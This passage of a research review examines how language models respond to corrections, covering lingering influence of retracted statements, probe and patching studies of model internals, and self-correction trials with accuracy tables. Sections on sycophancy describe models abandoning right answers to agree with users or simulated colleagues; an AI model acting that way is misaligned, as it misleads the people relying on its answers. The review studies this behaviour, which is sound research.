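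Turning thinking on reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to 1. This fits the explanation for the running-sum results, because the answer follows from a few stated rules that the model can go through again. However, GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points, so thinking doesn't always help, even when all the rules are stated.

DERELAB presents new facts that overturn a reasonable conclusion, so it doesn't test whether models correct mistakes. *DeltaLogic* (2026) comes closer to testing correction because it adds, removes or replaces one premise of a logic problem. It distinguishes models that keep an outdated conclusion from those that change one they should have kept. Small models that reasoned well about the original problem were not always better at revising their conclusions. *BayesBench* (2026) found that final accuracy can hide departures from rational updating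 in models' earlier estimates.

### Models also accept false corrections

A model that changes its answer after a true correction may only be doing what it is told, and it might change a right answer just as readily. Studies that use only true corrections can't rule this out, and the contextual drag study never labeled a right draft as wrong.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested whether simulated colleagues could correct models and whether they could mislead them. Four small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated colleagues and then answered again. The colleagues all gave the right answer in one condition and the same wrong answer in another. The table shows how often the models fixed a wrong answer or gave up a right one.

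| Model | Wrong answers fixed when all colleagues were right | Right answers given up when all colleagues were wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2% | 95.5% | +2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 79.6% | −20.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.9% | 61.3% | −21.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 18.4% | −13.4 |

The second column shows that Qwen2.5-7B follows the group almost regardless of who is right. From the first column alone, it would look almost perfect at correcting its errors.

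The negative differences don't prove that models find false corrections more convincing. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably harder for it, and the colleagues gave no reasons that could have helped. Qu et al. mention both possibilities. In their main comparison, colleagues who unanimously gave a wrong answer raised harmful changes by 47.3 points, while colleagues who unanimously gave the right one raised helpful changes by only 18.8. But the baseline already pulled models toward the truth, because three of its six colleagues gave the right answer and the others disagreed among themselves. This left more room for harm than for improvement.

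Asking the models to reconsider made them change their answers less often. It cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the colleagues were wrong, but it also cut helpful changes from 52.7% to 33.4% when all the colleagues were correct.

Larger and newer models show a similar trade-off. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on questions the models could answer correctly, adding to each question a claim that supported a wrong answer. The claim came from the user, an expert, a reference work, a lookup tool or some other source.

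All these sources changed some answers, and the more credible ones generally had more influence than the user. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. It made little difference whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer, so the models don't seem to change their answers mainly to please the user. They treat what they read as evidence and sometimes give it too much weight.

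In a mixed set of questions, where half of the user's suggestions were right and half wrong, Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 only 21%. When the prompt described the source of the suggestion as reliable, the rates rose to 98% for Sonnet 5 and 27% for Opus 5. Opus 5 seems much harder to mislead, but it also turned down corrections it should have accepted. Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy made models less responsive to reliable sources as well.

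Shapira and colleagues found part of the reason in two small models. They zeroed 1,000 of the models' billions of parameters, choosing ones that supported giving in to users. The models then gave in less often and kept about the same general abilities, but they also accepted fewer accurate corrections from reliable sources. So the two behaviors depend partly on the same parameters.

BeliefTrack suggests that the trade-off is avoidable in some settings. After training on the rules game, Qwen3.5-9B less often failed to update and was also less likely to follow someone who insisted on a wrong rule, although its training included no such remarks. The instructions in these games define exactly what counts as evidence, which is rarely so clear in ordinary conversations, so the model can check every claim.

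An experiment on retraction therefore needs false corrections as a control. Suppose a model has wrongly calculated that 17 items at 6 dollars each cost 112 dollars, and the user correctly says that the total is 102. In the control, the model has correctly calculated 102 and the user wrongly says that the total is 112, in the same words and at the same point in the conversation. In both versions, the user then asks for the total with 10 dollars added for shipping. A model that can tell true corrections from false ones answers 112 dollars both times, while one that accepts every correction answers 112 in the first version and 122 in the control. Researchers could subtract the rate at which a model accepts false corrections from the rate at which it accepts true ones.

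This control works only if the model can check the claim. When a shopkeeper says that free shipping starts at 50 dollars, or a user says that a meeting is on Monday, as in the sentences Ding used, the model cannot check the claim and should normally accept it. The useful test in such cases is whether the model also uses the new value in later tasks.

### Debriefing methods tried on models

Several of these experiments resemble methods that psychologists use to undo false beliefs in people, although most were not designed for that purpose. The table lists the closest match for each method.

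| Debriefing method | Closest test on a model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement of falsity | Cheng and colleagues label a draft's answer as wrong | Removed much of the loss on the puzzle, but made GPT-OSS-120B worse at math |
| Detailed correction | Xu and colleagues replace a wrong record with the right one | Qwen3.5-9B failed about 60% of the tests before training |
| Replacement explanation | None in these studies | Unknown |
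| Discrediting the source | Shapira and colleagues vary a source's stated accuracy, but at the same time as its claim | Models followed less accurate sources less often |
| Arguing the opposite | Cheng and colleagues have the model look for errors in the draft | Helped some models on some tasks and hurt GPT-OSS-20B in math |
| Supplied counterarguments | None with a suitable control | Unknown |
| Account of the perseverance process | Xu and colleagues tell the model how to handle corrected evidence, without explaining why old evidence lingers | Little benefit in Qwen3.5-9B |
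| Affirmation | The labeled prompt has the model write the verdict "Incorrect" | Not tested separately from the label |

As in the study by Clayton and colleagues, the affirmation always came together with the correction, so its own effect is unknown.

The two methods that have not been properly tested on language models, replacement explanations and ready-made counterarguments, are among those that worked best on people. A replacement explanation would be easy to try on a programming agent. Suppose the agent has wrongly blamed an outdated library for a failed test. Researchers could tell it only that the library is up to date in some runs, and in others add that the test failed because a file was missing. They could then give the agent a second failure that neither cause explains and count how often it blames the library again.

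## Measurements inside the model after a correction

When a model gives the old answer after a correction, it may not have registered the correction, or it may hold both versions and use the wrong one. The output alone can't show which happened, but researchers can examine the internals of open-weight models. Several recent studies have found the correct information there while the model was still giving the wrong answer.

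### Four methods and what each can prove

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal states. For example, to test whether a model represents a jar as removed from a box, they collect its states on many texts in which the jar was or wasn't removed and train the probe to tell the two cases apart. If the probe works on new texts, the states contain the information, but Wu and Shomali (2026) point out in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* that the model may never use it.

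Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested models that read instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" and then listed what a box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, a probe could read the removal from the states of both "jar" and "2". When the researchers erased the signal at "jar", the model listed the jar again. When they erased it at "2", the model didn't, so it wasn't relying on that signal.

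Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state. Xu and colleagues used it to improve a model's updating in the BeliefTrack games. If adding the vector changes the output as predicted, the vector's direction can control the output. This doesn't prove that the model normally makes the decision that way, and strong steering can produce text that the model would never write on its own.

Activation patching copies states from one run of a model into another. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) ran a model on two texts that were identical except that a box held a sock in one and a cup in the other. They then copied states from the sock run into the cup run, one position at a time. If the answer changes from "cup" to "sock", the copied state contains something that affects the answer. Patching alone doesn't show what that is,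 though using texts that differ in a single word narrows the possibilities.

Attention blocking stops some tokens from attending to others. If an effect disappears, the information must have traveled by the blocked route, but if the effect survives, the information may have taken another route. Blocking also puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training, so odd results are hard to interpret.

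### A reading the model has to abandon

The meeting sentences from the start of this report come from the end of a study by Ding that is mostly about grammar. The study uses what linguists call garden-path sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, then reaches "ran" and has to reinterpret the deer as the subject of a new clause. The rest of the sentence rules out the first reading without an explicit correction.

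Ding tested whether the abandoned reading still had an effect by following the sentence with an unrelated one that began "While the nurse washed". The model could treat "the baby" as what the nurse washed, or put a comma after "washed" and start a new clause with "the baby". If the abandoned reading still affects the model, it should favor the reading in which the nurse washes the baby.

A comma after "hunted" prevents the misreading, so the version with a comma is the obvious baseline. But a missing comma might also teach the model that this writer leaves commas out. Ding therefore made the same comparison with "slept", a verb that can't take an object, and subtracted the result:

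A = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

For each version of the sentence, the corresponding term measures how strongly the model favors the reading in which the nurse washes the baby. The difference, A, is the part of the effect that occurs only when the comma is missing and the verb can take an object.

A averaged 0.72 nats across 22 models. A shift of x nats multiplies the odds by eˣ, so the abandoned reading roughly doubled the odds. Ding also tested "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the man really does hunt the deer. The abandoned reading had 76% of the effect of this real one. That percentage is similar to the residual influence R, but it uses the real reading as the baseline instead of an uncorrected error.

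The effect was positive in all 22 models on both sets of sentences, though it was smaller on the second, with a median of 0.36 nats. It also appeared in text the models wrote freely, raising the share of continuations with an object by about 5 percentage points.

Ding then used patching to find where the effect came from. The model computes its states for "the deer" before it processes "ran", so they reflect the wrong reading, while the states for "ran into the woods" can reflect the right one. Ding replaced the states for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, in which the deer is already the subject. On average across nine models, 37% of the effect remained. In the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, only about 1% remained.

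Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" did not reduce the effect on average. In the two largest models, the replacement nearly doubled the effect, which suggests that the later states had been counteracting the abandoned reading. The models had kept their first interpretation and added something that partly canceled it. This resembles the idea that people store a denial as a note attached to the original claim.

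### A corrected statement

The meeting sentences are closer to an ordinary correction because they involve a false belief rather than a lingering grammatical pattern. Ding wrote 200 such texts from ten templates, which also covered facts like the city someone lives in or their profession. Each text ended with a phrase such as "To confirm, the meeting is on" and had a control like the dinner on Thursday.

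In eight of the nine models, the retracted statement raised the odds of the old value roughly twofold to tenfold (0.6 to 2.3 nats). In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it divided those odds by about 9.

The published results don't support Ding's conclusion that eight of the nine models "still prefer" a value after its correction, because they give the size of the pull but not how often the old value was more likely than the new one. If a model in the control gives Monday odds of 100 to 1 over Thursday, even the largest pull would leave the odds at about 10 to 1, and the model would nearly always write "Monday". The pull could still matter when the odds start close, or when a long task gives the old value many chances to appear.

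Ding also didn't test an uncorrected statement, so it is unknown how much of the error's effect survived the correction. The final prompt repeats the wording of the retracted sentence almost exactly, and language models tend to continue repeated text the way it went before. A question that depends on the day without using the same words would better test whether the old value affects reasoning.

### How the old value reaches the answer

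Ding used attention blocking to trace the route. Blocking the answer from reading the correction increased the pull in all nine models, so the correction had been reducing it. The table shows the results of blocking access to the old statement instead. In the third column, only the answer was blocked from reading the old statement, and in the last column, every later token was.

| Model | Odds of old value multiplied by | Pull left when the answer can't read the old statement | Pull left when no later token can |
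|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.2 | 110% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.0 | 164% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.8 | 134% | −6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.6 | 208% | −3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.8 | 112% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.6 | 48% | −20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.9 | 16% | 113% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.8 | −302% | 290% |

In the first five models, the answer was pulled toward the old value even when it couldn't attend to the old statement. Later tokens, including those in the correction, already contained information about the old value, and this information reached the answer through them. In two of these models, the pull grew by more than half when attention to the old statement was blocked, so direct access to the statement may have helped them reject the old value. Ding counts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a sixth model of this type, but its answer wasn't pulled toward the old value.

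In Llama-3.1-70B, about half of the old statement's pull on the answer depended on the answer reading that statement directly. Ding makes the same claim about Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, but in both models the pull grew when no later token could read the old statement. It should have vanished, because the old value then had no way to reach the answer. Something other than the old value must have contributed to the measured pull, so the evidence for direct reading is convincing only in Llama-3.1-70B.

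Ding also tested whether marking an error in advance helps. To do this, Ding took the states that a model computes for the old statement when the word "Mistake" comes before it, and copied them into the model's run on the text with the later correction. Ding had predicted that this would remove much of the pull, but at least 72% of it remained in all eight models. Replacing the states of the whole context reduced the pull further in most models and eliminated it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A warning before an error may therefore work mainly by changing how the model processes the text after the error. This complicates the suggestion that the label in the contextual drag study helped by changing the stored states of the draft.

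### Deleting only the original sentence

Software could try to remove an error from the context by deleting the wrong sentence's stored keys and values and keeping everything else. The model could then no longer attend to that sentence while answering, as in the table's third column. In the first five models, the sentence's whole pull on the answer would have remained.

Wu and Shomali give more direct evidence that the stored states of later tokens contain information from earlier text. Each of their texts listed the contents of several boxes, then gave an instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", which names no items. They hid the lists while the model answered, so it could use only the stored states of the instruction. Three ordinary models named the right item at most 6% of the time. With a small trained add-on that was active only during the answer, they were right 75%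 to 100% of the time. The add-on did not change the stored states, so those states must already have contained the information about the items.

An ordinary model seems to use such copies mainly to select which part of the text to attend to. When Wu and Shomali replaced the states of the instruction with states from a text about different items, the odds shifted toward the new item in all 32 cases of one test, but the answer changed in only one of them. This fits Ding's results, since a leftover value can shift the odds without determining the answer.

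Deleting the sentence from the text and having the model process everything after it again is safer, because the later states then can't draw on the deleted sentence. But this doesn't help with later text that repeats the error or builds on it. For example, a correction that says "on Monday, not Thursday" still leaves Thursday in the context, and a bill with the wrong shipping fee remains there even after someone deletes the false statement about free shipping.

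### When a model takes back its own answer

Ding's texts already contained a correction. Yang and Jia instead studied what happens inside a model that could correct itself but usually doesn't. They asked it to name, for example, a politician born in New York City or a child of a particular parent. They kept wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about them separately. For example, they would keep "Hillary Clinton" as a wrong answer to the first question if the model gave a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They then put the wrong answer back as the start of the model's reply and let it continue.

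A retraction here is a statement in the model's later output that its answer doesn't fit the question, whether or not a better answer follows. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers about birthplaces, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. For questions about parents, the rates were 15%, 1.5% and 3%, respectively. Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers about birthplaces.

These rates depend heavily on details of the test. Small changes to the prompt moved Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 6% to 47%. In 74% of cases, the model ended its reply right after the answer, which left no room for a retraction. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name to make the model continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers about birthplaces, though this made no difference on the questions about parents. Some failures to retract may therefore reflect a tendency to give short answers rather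 than persistence in the error.

Next, the researchers trained a probe on right and wrong answers to 2,400 unrelated questions and applied it to the models' own answers. It was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that the probe measures the model's momentary belief, and that models stand by wrong answers because they believe them at the time. Three measures of how unsure the model was predicted retraction barely better than chance, so the probe wasn't just detecting uncertainty.

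To test whether this signal affects behavior, Yang and Jia steered the models. They took the average difference between the states for right and wrong answers in the unrelated questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the state at the last token of the new answer. The three models retracted more than 70% of their answers when the state was pushed toward "wrong" and almost none when it was pushed toward "right".

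The 70% includes both right and wrong answers. The table shows this for Llama-3.1-8B on the birthplace questions, where the test had about equal numbers of each. The last column is calculated from the published precision, the share of retractions that were justified.

| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26% | 3% |
| Steered toward "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
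| Steered toward "right" | 1% | 0% |
| Steered by a second probe's verdict | 74% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% |

Steering every answer toward "wrong" makes the model retract nearly all of them, so it doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones. Yang and Jia therefore trained a second probe to predict whether an answer was correct and used its prediction to choose the steering direction. This worked almost as well as fine-tuning the model to add "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". After fine-tuning, the original probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better, so training seems to have changed more than the model's phrasing.

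Yang and Jia used patching to find out how the steering worked, copying parts of a steered run of Llama-3.1-8B into an unsteered one, again with "is" after the answer. Copying the attention weights on the answer raised the retraction rate for wrong answers only from 57% to 59%, while copying the values stored at the answer's last token raised it to 98%. Steering therefore works mostly by changing the stored values that later tokens use, and a correction added after the answer can't change those values.

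### Does the probe measure belief?

Yang and Jia partly identify belief by its link to retraction, which is a good reason to doubt that the probe measures belief. They would get the same results if the probe picked up how committed the model was to an answer, or how well the answer seemed to fit the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* similarly warns that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

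Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that a probe can follow the answer a model keeps, whether or not it is true. Tran trained a probe to tell right first answers from wrong ones, then applied it unchanged as the conversation continued. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer after being asked to answer again, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. The pattern held on new questions in only two of six models, so it may not apply widely. Tran also didn't steer the models to test cause and effect.

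The same study compared kinds of correction. Qwen2.5-7B fixed 12 of its 81 wrong answers when told only that it was wrong, and 65 when also told the right answer. This supports the prediction from research on people that a correction works better when it supplies a replacement. But the model was also easy to mislead. It gave up 71 of its 119 right answers when told only that it was wrong, and 77 when given a plausible wrong answer.

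*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that showing what a probe measures requires cases in which the possible targets disagree. Yang and Jia have such cases for truth and belief, since the model stands by false answers, but not for belief and commitment. One way to get them would be to ask further questions that depend on the original answer. If steering toward "wrong" changes the model's belief that Hillary Clinton was born in New York City, the model should also stop using that birthplace when asked, say, which other famous people were born in the same city.

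The closest thing to such a test is a small arithmetic experiment by Yang and Jia, who collected 188 solutions in which Llama-3.1-8B made a mistake and reached a wrong final answer. Steering toward "wrong" near the mistake led to the correct final answer in 38% of them. Steering toward "right" also did so in 18%, which suggests that disturbing the model at that point is sometimes enough to fix the answer. The 20-percentage-point difference is modest evidence that the signal affects the model's reasoning as well as whether it admits a mistake.

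*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B went off topic and then corrected itself with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right." Certain internal features were active while the model was off topic, became less active around the correction, and remained above their normal level afterwards. This could be a trace of the error, or the features may have been responding to the off-topic text, which was still in the context.

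### Keeping track of updated facts

Other studies look at facts that change within a text. Unlike an error, the old value was true when the text first gave it. But the model faces a similar task, since it has to use the new value while the old one is still in its context window.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations in which a user's preference changed several times, then asked for the current one. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old preference, a probe could still read the current one from their internal states. Out of 21 possible preferences, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

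In Qwen, the answer paid more attention to the old values when it was wrong than when it was right. Guo and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified one-layer model, in which the chance of copying a value equals the attention it gets. With k old values:

P(current) / P(any old value) = e^(s/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(sₖ/T))

Here, s is how well the current value matches the question, s₁ to sₖ are the same scores for the old values, and T sets how strongly attention favors the best match. If the current value's term is 3 and each old value's term is 1, the current value is chosen three times out of four when there is one old value, but only one time in three when there are six, even though it is still the best single match. If real models behave at all like this, an error repeated throughout a page of reasoning should be harder for a model to correct than one it wrote once.

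The same study found that naming the old value in a correction can lead a model to give it again. The researchers included a reminder that a preference was an earlier choice and no longer current. Moving the reminder closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, though GPT-4o never gave an old answer in either case. By contrast, people in Greenspan and Loftus's debriefing study did much better when the debriefing named the false detail. With a small model, it may be safer to state only the new value just before the question.

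An update can also work at first and fail later. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, the researchers replaced the update's key with one from a successful run. This fixed 92.8% of failures when the question came right after the update, but only 8.7% of the same failures when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between. A test that checks the answer only right after a correction could therefore miss a later failure.

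Guo and colleagues also corrected errors by redirecting attention from the old values to the current one. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%, and the model still got right every question it had answered correctly before. Restating the current value before the question raised Llama's accuracy only to 65%, but in Qwen2.5-3B it worked better than redirecting attention and brought accuracy to 99%. Both methods need software that has already identified the current value. The experiment therefore shows that attention helps control which value the model chooses, but not that models can find the right value unaided.

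Two studies of how models track the contents of boxes suggest why models don't apply an update consistently. Oh and Demberg found that after a swap, Gemma and Llama models keep the original record of which box holds what and apply the swap only when a question arrives. Tang and colleagues also found that models gather the information they need once the question specifies a box, rather than keeping a running record of every box. If corrections work the same way, a model has to apply the correction again each time it answers, so it may get one answer right and the next one wrong.

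Tang and colleagues also found that when models process a removal, they mark the object as gone without tying the mark to a particular box. Told to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat was really in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. A correction that worked this way could apply too broadly. For example, a model told that a meeting is not on Thursday might become less likely to say that anything else is on Thursday.

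In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), all 39 models had more difficulty recalling a new value after an old one than recalling the old value after a new one. People usually show the opposite pattern. Studies disagree about which old values models return by mistake. Guo and colleagues mostly saw recent ones, while *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that errors shift toward much earlier values as the number of updates grows.

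### Which models these findings cover

These methods need access to a model's internal states, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Ding's corrected statements are short templates, and most of the models tested on them were not trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because these often retract answers without prompting.

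The evidence on stronger models comes only from their answers. When a value changed 256 times, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 tests even after some reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues then tested models on logs of 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between warehouse slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about the final state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus's failures came from running out of room to answer. Both models were right every time when they were given the final state directly. Reasoning models can therefore still lose track of changes, but these logs require long chains of bookkeeping, and a model can make a mistake in them without being drawn to an old value. Only the companies that run these models can check whether the errors have the same cause as in the small models.

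## Trials of self-correction

Self-correction means that a model revises its own answer without being told the right one. The model has to notice the error if nobody points it out, replace the answer, and reason onward without the error. Suppose a model planning a trip writes that a train takes three hours when the timetable lists five. It may notice that three is wrong but change it to four, or it may correct the figure but keep a dinner reservation that only works if the train takes three hours.

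Reasoning models have become much better at noticing errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used a test in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a worked solution. On arithmetic problems, GPT-4 found it 44.0% of the time and the reasoning model o3 91.0%. On word-sorting problems, the figures were 35.0% and 64.3%.

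A model's internal states can also contain signs of an error that the model never mentions, and these signs don't necessarily help to fix it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict whether a piece of reasoning was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect example, the probe ranked them in the right order 95% of the time. Yet the model's stated confidence in wrong reasoning averaged 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 for correct reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tried to use the probe's signal to fix the errors, but failed. The probe may partly detect hard problems rather than errors, since it already ranked 79% of pairs correctly after the first step, when many of the errors had probably not happened yet.

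### The early trials

By 2023, several research groups had reported that models improved their answers by criticizing and revising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on help that a real user couldn't give. In those experiments, software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revision as soon as the model got it right, so the model never had a chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

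Huang and colleagues removed this help. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two reviews | CommonSenseQA, first answer | CommonSenseQA, after two reviews |
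|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Every model got worse on both tests, though some of the drops were small and all the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look plausible, and a request to look for problems may have pushed the models toward one of them.

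Another reported gain came from an incomplete first prompt. In a writing task with set requirements, earlier researchers had given the model fuller instructions when asking for feedback than when asking for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves in general tasks. Prompting did work in a few tasks that were unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where the model could check an answer piece by piece. Models could also correct themselves with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training.

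### When a second look lowers accuracy

A model that is good at fixing wrong answers can still lose accuracy by revising, because it may also spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as a formula. If A is the share of first answers that are right, then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a model gets 95 out of 100 questions right. If the revision fixes two of the five wrong answers and spoils four of the 95 right ones, the score falls to 93, even though the recovery rate is 40% and the harm rate only about 4%. At a given recovery rate, a more accurate model needs a lower harm rate for revision to improve its score.

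Zhang tested 29 open-weight models. Revising their answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. On the reading questions, prompts that urged the models more forcefully to change their answers led them to change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

Llama-3.1-8B had one of the largest gains on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%, but it also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its first score was very low for grade-school problems, so the model could probably have given better first answers. Kamoi and colleagues had criticized earlier studies for this flaw, among others. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, by contrast, started with 1,220 of 1,319 answers right, then corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong. This was not a fair test of its thinking, however, because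 the software cut off about half of its first attempts.

Newer models do better when they can check their answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on finding true and false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are easy to check, even when they are hard to find. After one revision, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. For each model, the revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

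The gains were less consistent when answers were harder to check. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and its score fell. But Gemini improved at least slightly on every test, so the claim that models can't correct their own reasoning no longer holds in general. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single first attempt, so their results don't show whether it is the best use of the extra computation.

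### Revising one attempt or making several

Instead of revising its answer, a model can solve the problem several times from scratch and take the most common answer, a method called majority voting. Cheng and colleagues found that failed drafts bias later attempts toward similar errors. They also compared majority voting with repeated revision in GPT-OSS-20B, where each revision started from the model's previous attempt, whether right or wrong. Accuracy fell over successive rounds of revision, while majority voting improved steadily as the number of attempts grew.

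Zhang's formula helps explain why more rounds may not help. If the recovery rate r and the harm rate h stay the same in every round, accuracy stops changing when the gains equal the losses:

(1 − A) × r = A × h, so A = r / (r + h)

If each round of self-correction fixes 20% of the wrong answers and makes 10% of the right answers wrong, accuracy moves toward 67% from any starting point. A model that begins at 80% drops to 76% after one round and keeps falling. In practice these rates will change, since the errors left after a few rounds are probably the hardest to fix.

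In majority voting, by contrast, each attempt begins without the others in its context, so a mistake in one can't influence the next. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right and its attempts are independent, the majority of nine attempts will be right 73% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if the wrong attempts are spread over several answers.

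Voting also did better than having models criticize each other. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate GSM8K problems over two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy. A vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

Voting can't help if the model usually makes the same mistake. With a 40% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority of nine attempts would be right only 27% of the time. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, which is easy with numbers but hard with essays or proofs. Even when voting works, it outvotes the wrong attempts rather than retracting them.

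Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped Gemma3-12B on a running-sum task. The model produced several answers at each turn, and the software kept the most common one. All the answers came from the same conversation, so they shared any errors it already contained. The model gave these answers without writing out its reasoning, and letting it do so improved the results much more than voting did for the same number of tokens.

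In the same task, they also asked models to recheck the previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This raised accuracy in the early turns for Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They often overthought the check and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes in the process.

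GPT-OSS-20B's performance may have declined partly because of the instruction to check a draft, which had already hurt this model in the main contextual drag experiment. Repeated revision might do less harm to a model that handles such checks better.

### The same error from a user

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by presenting the same error either in the user's message or as the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to faulty steps in competition mathematics.

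Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75% (1 − 20/80). The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without extended thinking, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had little or none. One version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on reasoning traces corrected its own errors slightly more often than the user's on two of the three sets of problems.

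The result shows that many of these models could have fixed the error, but not that they failed because the error was their own. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears. A user's error comes before a new reply, while the model's own error comes in the middle of a reply that already looks finished. In Yang and Jia's tests, for example, Llama-3.1-8B often ended its reply right after a wrong answer.

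Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The word makes the model continue, but it also suggests that something is wrong. Tsui's problems all contain errors, so they can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Von Recum and colleagues found some reassuring evidence in reasoning models working on logic problems. When they added "Wait" after a correct step, the share of problems that the models usually solved changed by less than one percentage point.

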